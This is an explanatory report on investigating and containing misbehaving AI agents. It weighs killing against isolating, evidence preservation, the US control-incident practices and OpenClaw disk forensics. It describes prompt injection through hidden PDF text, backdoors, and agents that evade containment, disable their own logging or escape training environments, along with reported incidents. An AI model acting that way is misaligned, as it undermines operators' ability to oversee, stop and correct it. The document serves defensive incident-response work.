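# Isolating misbehaving AI agents to preserve evidence

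## What an AI agent consists of and what stopping it destroys

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Companies run agents to write code, answer customers and operate business systems, often for hours without a person watching each action. Sometimes an agent does something its operator did not want, such as deleting data, sending unrequested messages or getting into a system outside its task. The operator then has reason to shut the agent down at once to stop the harm, but also needs to find out why it happened, and some of the evidence may exist only inside the running agent.

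"Shutting down" an agent can mean terminating, suspending or isolating it, and these differ in what they destroy. Terminating an agent ends its processes and discards whatever they held only in memory. Suspending it halts the processes but leaves their memory in place. Isolating it removes its access to outside systems but keeps its state, and the agent may continue running.

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. For four months the agent has read a mailbox, opened the attached PDFs, compared the amounts with purchase orders in the accounting system, and prepared payments for a clerk to approve, all without trouble. One afternoon a network monitor shows the agent uploading invoice files to an address that nobody at the company recognises. The engineer on duty can kill the process in a few seconds. What would the company lose if the engineer did that?

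### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is its model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The invoice company rents its model, so the weights are stored on the provider's machines and nothing the engineer does will destroy them. The serving system is the provider's hardware and software that runs the model and routes requests to it. It is less dependable as evidence, because the provider can update it or replace the model without telling customers.

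The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. In the example, it runs on the company's own server, with its code on disk and its working state in RAM. Its most important product is the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step, including instructions, history, documents and tool results. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) point out in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* that the model reads only what the harness puts there. The harness turns each tool result into text, often shortens it before the model receives it, and may drop it a few turns later.

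Many agents also have long-term memory, which outlasts a single task. For example, OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, keeps its memory mainly as plain text files, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The invoice agent might have a similar file of notes, such as which supplier sends credit notes separately. Killing the process doesn't change the file, but the agent rewrites its notes as it works, so the file on disk today may differ from what the model read on the day under investigation.

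Tools are the programs and services the agent can call. Here they are a connector to the mailbox, another to the accounting system, and a package from a public registry that converts PDFs to text. To use them, the agent needs credentials (passwords or access tokens), some of which last only minutes or hours. Credentials can sit in the same environment as the agent's code or somewhere safer. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes moving them out of the sandbox, the restricted environment where the company's hosted agents run code, into a separate vault. In the older design, an attacker could obtain the credentials just by getting the model to read its own environment.

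The rest is ordinary computer files and processes: PDFs unpacked into a temporary folder, scripts the model wrote, and the processes those scripts started.

### Collecting first what disappears first

Investigators of computer break-ins faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In the best-practice document *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227), Brezinski and Killalea (2002) advise collecting evidence in "order of volatility", starting with what disappears fastest. Their example begins with the processor's registers and cache, then memory and the tables of running processes and network routes, then temporary files, then the disk. Remote logs, the physical layout of the network and archival media come last. They warn against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, partly because an attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence.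 They also ask for a chain of custody, a record of who held each item and when, and suggest checksums and signatures to help prove that nobody altered the evidence.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt the order to AI systems. Their list has nine layers:

1. memory on the chips that run the model
2. the assembled context
3. network and tool traffic in transit
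4. the host computer's memory
5. serving logs
6. document stores that the agent searches
7. stored action records and agent memory
8. model weights
9. training data and its history

Much of the upper part of this list cannot be recovered unless somebody prepared for it. If no network capture was running when the invoice agent began its uploads, starting one later will not recover the traffic it missed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe recovery of chip memory as largely aspirational with current tools, and present their whole workflow as a first framework that nobody has yet tried on a body of real cases.

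AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), a playbook for the first four hours of an incident, uses the same reasoning to order the operator's responses. The operator first revokes the agent's credentials at the services it uses, then disconnects the network, then suspends the process, and kills it only if nothing else stops the harm. Each step stops more of the agent's activity but also destroys more evidence. The playbook is at version 0.1, and it was written from public accounts of incidents and has not yet been tried in one. The main options for the invoice agent compare roughly as follows.

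| Part of the invoice agent | Process killed | Process suspended | Network cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context in memory | Lost, unless a log has it | Intact | Intact, but changes while the agent runs |
| Transcript and notes on disk | Remain until routine clean-up | Remain | Remain, but the agent can still alter them |
| Temporary files | Remain on an ordinary disk; vanish with a disposable container | Remain | Remain until some program deletes them |
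| Upload script the agent started | May keep running | May keep running, unless suspended as well | Runs, but sends nothing |
| Connection to the unknown address | Closes, if the killed process held it | Open until the other end gives up | Carries nothing and soon times out |
| Short-lived access token | Gone from memory, but valid until it expires | In memory, and valid until it expires | In memory, and valid until it expires |

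Killing the agent may not stop the harm, because a script that it launched as a separate process, such as the upload script in the table, can keep running. So can scheduled tasks, sub-agents and cloud jobs, all of which AI Investigations tells responders to search for after a kill. If a copy of the access token has already left the organization, whoever holds it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it at the service, whether or not the agent is still running.

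Cutting the network carries risks. Brezinski and Killalea mention "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they detect that they are offline. If an outside provider hosts the agent's model, cutting the network also prevents the harness from reaching the model. The harness may retry a few times, report an error and exit, which would accidentally terminate the agent. The engineer would do better to block every address except the model provider's, or to suspend the process before cutting the network.

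### Does termination destroy evidence?

AI Investigations argues against killing an agent because doing so destroys the context and in-memory state, which are often the only record of why the agent acted. This claim is too strong for many agents because of how language models work.

Most models keep nothing between calls. Anthropic's guide to its basic programming interface, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless, which means that the caller sends the full conversation every time. When the invoice agent takes its fortieth step, the harness sends the model the instructions and the record of the previous thirty-nine steps, and the model returns the next action. Because the model builds up no memory of its own, none is lost when the process stops. If the company running the agent has a complete transcript (the stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls),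 it can in principle rebuild the context of step forty and give it to the same model again.

This argument even takes some of the urgency out of the most volatile layer. The chips that run a model hold intermediate numbers, which the model computes from its weights and the context. Anyone who has both can compute them again, apart from small numerical differences. (Some of these numbers also last longer than one would expect. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, may keep them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests.)

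Anthropic has built a commercial service on the principle. In the first version of Managed Agents, the harness, the sandbox and the session record shared one container, a packaged computing environment that operators can discard and recreate. If the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the record to a log outside the harness, where entries can be added but not changed. Anthropic says that "nothing in the harness needs to survive a crash" now, because a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the log allows a whole run to be reconstructed. However, the company is describing its own product, and it moved the record to solve the problem of crashes. Resuming a task after a crash takes less information than explaining what the agent did.

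LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, can hold an agent's saved states in RAM, where they are all lost when the process restarts, or write them to a database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves session transcripts on the user's disk and deletes them after 30 days by default. Anthropic notes that these transcripts include anything that passes through a tool. The same kill command can therefore destroy almost none or nearly all of the evidence, depending on a setting chosen before the incident.

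The provider may also have a copy, but nobody should rely on that. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. For customers with its "zero data retention" arrangement, the logs exclude that content, with narrow exceptions. Policies differ between companies and are still changing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Anthropic had begun requiring business customers of its most capable models to accept 30 days of data retention, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping business customers' data.

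Anthropic's *Release notes* record that since November 2, 2026, developers have been able to try "message threads", an exception to statelessness in which the provider's server holds the conversation and the harness sends only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. If the invoice agent used this feature and kept a poor log of its own, an engineer who suspended it and then waited ten minutes would have let the thread expire.

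### What a transcript misses

The argument from stateless models needs a complete transcript, and few transcripts are complete. The best measurements come from Sehgal and colleagues, who studied an agent that diagnoses computer faults from detailed records of Linux activity. Over 720 runs, its tools returned 11,189 results, and the harness truncated 3,827 of them before the model read them. It truncated them at a fixed length, so the model lost whatever came last. One field in the truncated results reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another field in the same results reached it in 99.3%. The researchers could trace this because their transcripts stored both the full result and the text the model received. They note that an ordinary run log stores only the text the model received.

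Logging only what the tool returned, or only what the model received, can mislead investigators. Suppose the accounting system's entry for a supplier ends with a warning that the account is under investigation, and the harness cuts the warning off. The agent would seem to have ignored a warning it never received if only the full entry were logged, and investigators would not learn of the warning if they had only the shortened entry. The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of task, so the one-third figure will not carry over to other agents, though the defect might. Sehgal and colleagues examined seven agent frameworks and found two that also cut tool output by position, regardless of its structure. One keeps only the first 500 characters, and the other removes the middle of any output longer than 20,000 characters.

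Many harnesses also discard context by design. When a conversation grows too long, they replace its older part with a summary, which is called compaction. The original messages are recoverable only if the harness or another system saved them first.

Recent models write out a chain of thought before they act, which is the closest thing an investigator has to a record of why an agent acted as it did. The large providers withhold it. Anthropic's guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. Customers get a summary written by a different model or, by default on recent models, an empty field. Either way, they also get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the harness sends back at the next step. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with optional summaries and encrypted reasoning. The invoice company can store the encrypted text but cannot read it.

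The company cannot freely experiment with the encrypted reasoning either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on several recent Claude models, the interface now checks that the earlier context is unchanged whenever a harness sends encrypted reasoning back. If the context has changed, the request fails unless the caller chooses to continue without that reasoning. On some of these models, the reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. Anthropic's purpose is to stop competitors from extracting its models' reasoning to train their own, but the restrictions also limit investigations. The obvious test in the invoice case is to remove one suspicious email from the recorded context and see whether the agent still uploads the files. On these models, the company would have to run that test without the reasoning the agent produced after reading the email. An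 outside forensic firm working from its own account could lose the reasoning even if it left the context unchanged.

The same context does not always produce the same action. For this reason, Sehgal and colleagues ran each test recording three times, even though they had set the model's randomness to zero. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list other factors that may affect whether an action can be repeated, including the exact model version, the state of the tools and the provider's routing.

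The argument from statelessness applies only to the model and its input, not to the computer around the model. A transcript records that the invoice agent ran a script and what the script printed, but not what the script did without printing anything. The script may have been in a temporary folder that is now empty. The memory of the upload process may contain the list of files still to send, the open connection gives the address at the other end, and a token in memory identifies the account in use. The PDF converter might even be sending the files by itself, without a tool call, in which case the transcript would show only an agent processing invoices.

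Terminating an agent therefore nearly always destroys evidence about the surrounding computer, but it destroys evidence about the model's input only where logging was poor. The operator can check the logging before anything goes wrong.

### Four explanations and their repairs

The invoice files are going to a stranger's address, and there are four broad explanations for it.

**Model drift** is a change in behaviour that comes from the model, its settings, the system serving it or its accumulated memory, with no attacker involved. The provider may have released a new version last week, or the agent may have misread an email and recorded in its notes that copies of invoices should go to this address. The repair is to restore the earlier version or settings, or to correct the notes. If the fault is the provider's, other customers may be affected too.

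**A compromised dependency** is a package, tool or service that the agent relies on and someone has tampered with. The latest release of the PDF converter might contain a few lines that send every file it opens to an attacker. Changing the model would not fix this, so the company has to remove that release, return to a clean one and replace every credential the package could have read.

**An attack**, in the narrower sense used here, means that an outsider steers the agent or takes over its accounts directly. A common method is prompt injection, which plants instructions in text the agent reads, such as a line of white-on-white text in a supplier's PDF. The company must find every copy of the planted text, including any in the agent's notes, and restrict what the agent may do after reading mail from strangers. Reinstalling the software would not help much, because the PDF would still be in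 the mailbox and the new agent would open it.

The remaining possibility is **misbehaviour by an unchanged and unattacked model**. Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist on keeping this as a null hypothesis so that investigators do not assume an adversary is behind every incident. For example, the agent may have been instructed to make sure the auditors have copies, and sent them to a former auditor whose address it found in an old thread. There is no attacker to lock out, and an agent restored from last month's backup could do the same thing again. The company therefore has to change the instructions or the permissions, ask for a better-trained model, or take the task away from agents.

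*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes two coarser categories: AI under attack, and misuse or malfunction. Prompt injection and supply-chain tampering both fall under attack, although repairs start in the mailbox for the first and in the list of installed packages for the second. AI Investigations uses five hypotheses, including misconfiguration by the operator and the possibility that the report is wrong and a person was responsible. It also warns that causes can combine. If an agent copies an injected instruction into its notes, the result may look like drift by the time anyone investigates, weeks after the original email has gone.

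The evidence for each explanation is in a different part of the agent. Drift shows up in version records, settings and the history of the notes file. Tampering shows up in package files and running processes, and an injection shows up in the context. To conclude that an unchanged model misbehaved on its own, investigators have to check all of these places, find nothing and, ideally, reproduce the behaviour by replaying the run. This conclusion is therefore the hardest to support once the process has been killed. An engineer who kills the invoice agent and finds a clean transcript the next morning cannot tell whether the model sent the files or the PDF converter sent them on its own.

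## The US incident practices of October 2026: cut off, suspend or shut down

On October 16, 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that act outside their instructions. This followed several incidents in which agents under test got into real outside systems. US government documents now use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.

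### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) is mainly for AI developers and outside testers that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, which would include the invoice company. The practices cover five stages.

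| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Mitigate and shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Tell the public |

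Some of the preparations affect what an investigator can find later. The agencies advise operators to limit agents to an approved list of network addresses where possible, and to send their traffic through a monitored gateway. These measures would probably have blocked the uploads at the invoice company and recorded the attempts. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which means machines or containers used for only one run. This makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind for the next run, but discards temporary files that an investigator may want.

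For the response itself, the practices call for preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs and analysing root causes, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. They also call for after-action reports and for stronger controls before the agents resume. (They do less for the people harmed, in the view of Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*)

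The practice numbers are probably just labels, so they do not show whether to stop the agent or save the evidence first. Saving evidence is practice 5 and shutdown is practice 6, and one trade-press summary, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), puts the word "then" between them. The agencies' own overview does not include that word, and their introduction asks organisations to consult and apply the practices continuously throughout an incident. Other practices are also numbered out of chronological order. An operator would test its monitors (practice 4) before relying on them (practice 3), and would warn affected parties (practice 8) long before it was ready to restart the agent (practice 7).

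### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers explicit and implicit measures that limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. The event need not affect anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. If the gateway had blocked the invoice agent's first upload, the company would plausibly have had a near-miss.

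Hoefer's example of a control incident involves an Anthropic model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there over several months. Nobody had attacked the model or told it to file them.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, if an agent acts on a prompt injection or because someone deliberately built a backdoor into its model, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it cannot be the primary cause of a control incident. The category exists to separate control incidents, which the agencies describe as having the AI system as their source, from cybersecurity incidents, which they describe as having a system or information as their target. One event can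 be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative.

In the invoice case, the engineer sees the same uploads whatever the cause, but the classification changes with it:

- If hidden text in a supplier's PDF told the agent to send the files, an adversary instructed it, and this is a cybersecurity incident.
- If the PDF converter sent the files by itself, the agent took no action at all. This too is a cybersecurity incident.
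- If the agent misread an innocent email and saved the wrong address in its notes, nobody instructed it, and the company has had a control incident.
- If the agent had orders to make sure the auditors had copies, and sent them to a former auditor, the answer depends on how far those orders went. Investigators would need their exact wording, which is in the context.

The company therefore needs evidence of the cause before it can classify the event. Backdoors are the hardest to classify. Someone has trained the model to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger, which can be an ordinary-looking phrase. The transcript would then show normal input followed by an unexplained action, just as it would if an untampered model had misbehaved on its own. Telling the two apart may require testing the weights or searching the training data, and a company that rents its model has access to neither.

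The word "primary" in the footnote also matters. If an adversary used hidden text to request one invoice, and the agent sent all of them and then switched off its own logging, the adversary instructed the first action but perhaps not the rest. Investigators can tell these actions apart only if the record is detailed enough to show which text led to each step.

NSA (2026), which announced the practices four days later, defined control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The uploads caused by the hidden text in the PDF would count under this definition because the user never intended them, but a breach that stayed inside a test environment might not. A company using the press release could therefore classify the same event differently from one using the guidance.

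An operator can still report an incident before it knows the cause. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force has said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it is looking at hacks and jailbreaks as well as control failures. A first report would have to leave the incident unclassified, which is useful only if the operator keeps the evidence needed to classify it later.

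Little in American law requires a company to preserve evidence when its AI agent misbehaves. State AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. The federal practices are voluntary. On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department added some pressure with a memo, described by Robinson (2026) in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. Prosecutors assessing a company should now ask whether its records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and of the human instructions and warnings around it, and whether the company can justify a zero-data-retention arrangement with its model provider. The memo creates no new legal duty and does not require any particular way of keeping records.

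Companies also have a reason to prefer sparse records. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report is valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when.

More detailed federal advice on evidence may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. The meeting covered attacks on AI systems as well as misuse and malfunction, a wider scope than that of the October practices. The report lists areas for future work, including monitoring, evidence collection and an update of SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to computer security incidents.

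### Kill first or isolate first

NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to build ways to rapidly "block, contain, or terminate" an agent, but they don't rank the three in that passage. One of the two main positions on what to do first is to kill the process at once. The other, set out in AI Investigations' playbook, is to revoke the credentials, then cut the network, then suspend the process, and kill it only if all of that fails.

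The best argument for killing an agent's process is that the agent can then no longer respond to being contained. An agent left running receives an error message when its credentials stop working, and it may treat the error as one more obstacle. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes how an agent under test that fails at first can plan again, try another tool, delegate the work or find an unexpected route to its goal. Under the October practices, developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. If the invoice agent lost its access to the mailbox, it might search the server and find an administrator's password in an old setup script.

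Killing the agent is also simple, because the engineer needs only one command and does not have to know which accounts the agent uses. If a complete log exists outside the harness, the context survives the kill. OpenAI takes a similar approach with models in training, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. It trains them without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

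In December 2026, CISA also called for faster containment of intrusions involving AI agents, and for organisations to authorise the necessary steps in advance, as Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. The advice concerns outside attackers who use AI. Their victims have no agent of their own to preserve, so the advice supports acting quickly more than it supports shutting an agent down.

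Shutdown can also fail. In September 2026, OpenAI's kill switch failed after a model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An operator that plans only for shutdown has no fallback if the kill switch fails.

The case for isolating first comes from ordinary computer forensics, where Brezinski and Killalea had already warned against shutting a machine down too early. The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity*, a joint advisory of September 2020. They told responders to collect logs, data and other traces before taking mitigating steps, and to choose steps that would not alert the intruder. One common mistake they list is mitigating a system before protecting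 its data. Doing so can destroy what was in memory and lead the intruder to change methods.

However, the 2020 advisory only partly supports AI Investigations, because the same list includes a warning against resetting credentials too early. The agencies reasoned that an intruder probably has several credentials and will switch to another or create new ones. Taken literally, this warning conflicts with the playbook's first step.

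The five agencies were thinking mainly of human intruders, who may spend months inside a network. Watching such a person for a few more hours does little harm compared with losing track of them. An agent that acts every few seconds can do far more in those hours. Secrecy also matters only if there is somebody to alert. A stranger who planted the text in the PDF and is collecting the invoices will realize from a sudden silence that the company has noticed, but if the model misbehaved by itself, there is nobody to alert. So even the right order of steps depends partly on the cause, which the engineer does not yet know.

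Containment itself can also do damage, which is a problem for both positions. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers with security incidents, lists mistakes those customers make when they improvise. They kill an agent and corrupt the state of downstream systems, roll back a model and break services that depend on it, or isolate a vector store (a database in which an agent looks up documents by meaning) and take down production. Saul argues that the containment in such cases does more damage than the attacker. The slides give no cases or figures, so it is unclear how often this happens.

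The first of these mistakes could happen at the invoice company. If the engineer kills the agent after it has marked an invoice as processed but before it has prepared the payment, the supplier may never get the money. If the agent prepares the payment first and is killed before marking the invoice, a replacement may prepare a second payment. Suspending the agent also leaves the job half finished, but the memory still shows where it stopped. Cutting the network can interrupt a job too, so isolation is not a safe default either.

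Saul proposes making a decision tree for each component in advance. It should set out what the component does for the business, how staff could contain it, the consequences of each option and who has the authority to accept them. A company could reasonably end up with a different first step for each agent.

### Counting the calls

Suppose, using invented figures, that the invoice agent makes 20 tool calls a minute, a snapshot takes 60 seconds and revoking the agent's credentials takes 10 seconds. If the engineer revokes the credentials first, the agent can make about 3 more calls before they stop working. If the engineer takes the snapshot first, the agent can make about 23, because its credentials also stay valid during the snapshot.

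Whether a snapshot is worth 20 extra calls depends on what the calls do. The company may accept them in exchange for a good record if each sends another invoice to a stranger who already has 400, but not if each deletes a table from the accounting system. The estimate of 20 applies only if the agent keeps working during the snapshot. Some snapshot tools freeze a process while they copy it, which prevents most of the extra calls.

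To compare more of the options, suppose that killing or suspending the agent takes 5 seconds, cutting the network takes 10, and the engineer does one thing at a time.

| Order of steps | Calls before the agent halts | Time the credentials stay valid | What happens to the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill, revoke | About 2 | 15 seconds | Lost |
| Snapshot, kill, revoke | About 22 | 75 seconds | Kept, but it changed during the copying |
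| Revoke, cut network, suspend, snapshot | About 8, of which 3 with valid credentials | 10 seconds | Kept, with the agent's reactions to the errors |
| Suspend, revoke, cut network, snapshot | About 2 | 15 seconds | Kept, as it was after 5 seconds |

On these figures, suspending first allows as few calls as killing the agent does, and fewer than the playbook's order does, while still saving the memory. Credentials are revoked only five seconds later than under the playbook's order. But the playbook's order has other advantages. Suspending the agent can leave the separate upload script running, whereas a revoked credential stops working for every program and person that has a copy. Some operators also cannot suspend the agent, because it runs on another company's machines.

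The result also depends heavily on the invented times. If the engineer has to search 40 servers for the right process, suspension might take five minutes and allow 100 calls. Revocation can be slow too. Saul observes that AI systems create service accounts, access keys and other credentials that never appear in responders' inventories, so teams do not know how to revoke them. The 10-second figure is realistic only for a company that already has a list of the agent's credentials and has practised revoking them.

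As a real-world comparison, 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. An agent working at the invoice agent's pace would make up to 12 calls in those 35 seconds. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026.

These differences are small compared with the delays before anyone acts. If the engineer needs approval from a manager who takes ten minutes to answer, the agent makes 200 calls in that time. This is a good reason to grant the authority to act in advance, as both CISA and Saul recommend. Detection can take far longer. Hoefer mentions a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company detected only in late September. After two months, the process may well have ended long ago, and it hardly matters whether the first step takes 10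 seconds or 60.

### Coordinated shutdown

The table counts only the agent's own calls, not the work of the scripts, scheduled tasks and sub-agents that can keep running after it stops. The agent may also have saved instructions or changed settings that will affect other programs later. Lu proposes "coordinated shutdown" to deal with all of this together. It is one of five design patterns for testing agents safely, and Lu presents it as an architecture without reporting any trials.

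Stopping an agent can also trigger a new task. In Lu's example, a program waits for a regular signal from the agent and starts the task when the signal stops. Engineers use this setup for harmless purposes, such as restarting a crashed service. The invoice agent might have used it to have a second copy take over if the first failed. Killing the first copy would then have launched the second, which would have continued the uploads.

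Coordinated shutdown depends on a record made beforehand. While an agent works, its environment records every task the agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks, and the permissions each one uses. The agent must not be able to change this record or the shutdown controls. When a person or system orders a stop, a controller looks up the related tasks, cancels those that are running or pending, disables the schedules and revokes the access. In the signal example, it must disable the waiting task before it stops the agent.

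This complicates the case for suspending first, since a suspended agent sends no signals either. With a good record, the controller can find and disable the waiting task within moments. Without one, the engineer must either search for such tasks while the agent keeps running or halt it without knowing what that will trigger. Revoking credentials first, as in AI Investigations' order, would keep a second copy of the agent that starts up with the same credentials from reaching the mailbox or the accounting system. This may be the best reason to keep revocation at the top of the list. But revocation would not stop a task that needs no credentials, such as one that wipes the local disk.

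The record can also have gaps. It will list a sub-agent that the harness started at the agent's request, but it may miss a program that one of the agent's scripts launched indirectly. Under the October practices, operators should identify and restrict the ways an agent could keep something running or communicate without permission. Restricting these also makes the record more complete.

Lu also points out that shutdown affects only what the evaluator still controls. Stopping the agent may not undo changes it has already made to another organisation's system or retrieve information it has sent out, and it won't bring back the invoices that have already reached the unknown address.

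Lu would sometimes let a misbehaving agent continue during testing so that evaluators can see what it does next. Evaluators must stop it if it threatens the outer boundary that protects real systems, if it reaches a preset limit or if they can no longer monitor it properly. The invoice company has no such outer boundary, and its agent handles real suppliers' documents. For systems in production, Lu advises blocking or containing the activity, and escalating to a person or shutting down the agent depending on how severe and urgent the risk is.

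Coordinated shutdown can also destroy evidence, because cancelling a pending task may delete it. The engineer should first copy the queue and the schedules, which usually takes much less time than copying memory. They may be the clearest evidence of what was going to happen next. If the invoice agent had scheduled another upload for midnight, the entry would show that the agent, not the PDF converter, was responsible for the uploads, though investigators would still have to find out whether anyone had told the agent to make them.

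## OpenClaw: what can be recovered from a stopped or frozen agent

If the invoice agent ran on OpenClaw, the midnight upload would still be on its schedule after the agent was killed. OpenClaw, which people run on their own machines, saves its scheduled tasks to a file, along with many other records of its activity. In April 2026, Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert, two forensics researchers in Germany, published *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, which they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant. They examined only the disk, so their findings are a fair guide to what an investigator can recover after the agent's process is killed.

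### What OpenClaw leaves on disk

Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine. They performed one action at a time, such as sending a voice message, adding a calendar event or having the agent start a sub-agent, and saved an image of the whole disk after each one. Comparing each image with the previous one showed which files the action had created, changed, renamed or deleted. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, read OpenClaw's source code to learn what the files were for, and checked the files' contents against what they had typed.

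Their Agent Artifact Taxonomy sorts the traces into five "planes".

| Plane | What it covers | Example from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent reached its decisions | "Thinking" blocks in a session transcript |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent is and what it may do | The settings file, with the model, message channels and permissions |
| Knowledge and recall | What the agent has accumulated | Daily notes and a long-term memory file |
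| Communication and I/O | Who exchanged messages with it, and how | A Telegram message with the sender's name, ID and the time |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | A tool call and its result |

Gruber and Hilgert tested the taxonomy against published lists of traces from two other systems, Microsoft's AutoGen agent framework and the ChatGPT mobile app, and every AI-specific trace fitted one of its categories. This is a weak test, because categories this broad would fit almost anything. The taxonomy is probably more useful as a checklist of evidence to look for. The earlier investigators of AutoGen recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls, and Gruber and Hilgert point out that those investigators had not considered looking for either.

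The session transcript is the most informative source. Each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so an examiner can list what the agent did, in order, with the inputs and outputs. The examiner can also work backwards from an upload to see whether a user's message, a note in memory or a scheduled task came before it. Some labels are misleading. When OpenClaw starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels the instructions as coming from the "user", although the main agent wrote them.

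Examiners can also partly recover earlier states of the agent. OpenClaw keeps dated backups of its settings, which show roughly what the agent could do on a given day. It keeps no such backups of the agent's memory files, but the transcript records the text whenever the agent reads or edits one with its tools. In the invoice case, the transcript could show which day the agent wrote the stranger's address in its notes. It would not show changes that a person or another program made directly to the file.

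Deleting a session in OpenClaw only renames its transcript, so the contents are still there. OpenClaw also writes a separate running log, and a tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes logs more than 24 hours old, so an engineer who killed the agent on Friday and restarted it on Monday to see whether it still misbehaved would erase Friday's log. The log is also in the system's temporary folder, which many Linux machines empty when they reboot.

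Even with the whole disk, the researchers could not recover the context that the model had read, because OpenClaw does not save it. OpenClaw sometimes saves a list of the files it included, but the list may be missing or describe only the latest state. The reasoning was incomplete too, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sent OpenClaw only summaries of it. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries informative, but they cite research showing that models often leave out what influenced their answers.

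Repeating a request did not always produce the same traces. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file of things to check periodically. An examiner who finds no scheduled task therefore cannot conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts were the same each time.

The study used one version of OpenClaw, from February 2026, on one operating system, and the software changes quickly. The study also covered only the disk, which is a more important limitation for the invoice case. If the PDF converter uploaded something on its own, the upload would show up only in network records or in the memory of the running processes.

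### Suspending and copying a live agent

On Linux, an engineer can suspend one process with a single command or freeze all the processes in a container together. Freezing the container is safer here because it also stops any upload script inside it. *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction* (Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues, 2026) reports freeze times of less than half a millisecond for a small web application and about 8 milliseconds for NGINX, a widely used web server. Freezing doesn't copy the evidence, so somebody still has to take a snapshot. Until then, the evidence stays in RAM, where a reboot or power cut would destroy it.

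Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run containers across groups of machines, has a function for this. It calls the snapshot a checkpoint. The function has been on by default since version 1.30, according to CRIU's *Kubernetes* page, and works as follows:

1. An administrator sends a request to the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages the containers on one machine.
2. The kubelet passes the request to the container software, which calls CRIU, a Linux tool that copies running processes.
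3. CRIU freezes the container's processes and saves their memory, open files and network connections, and a record of which process started which.
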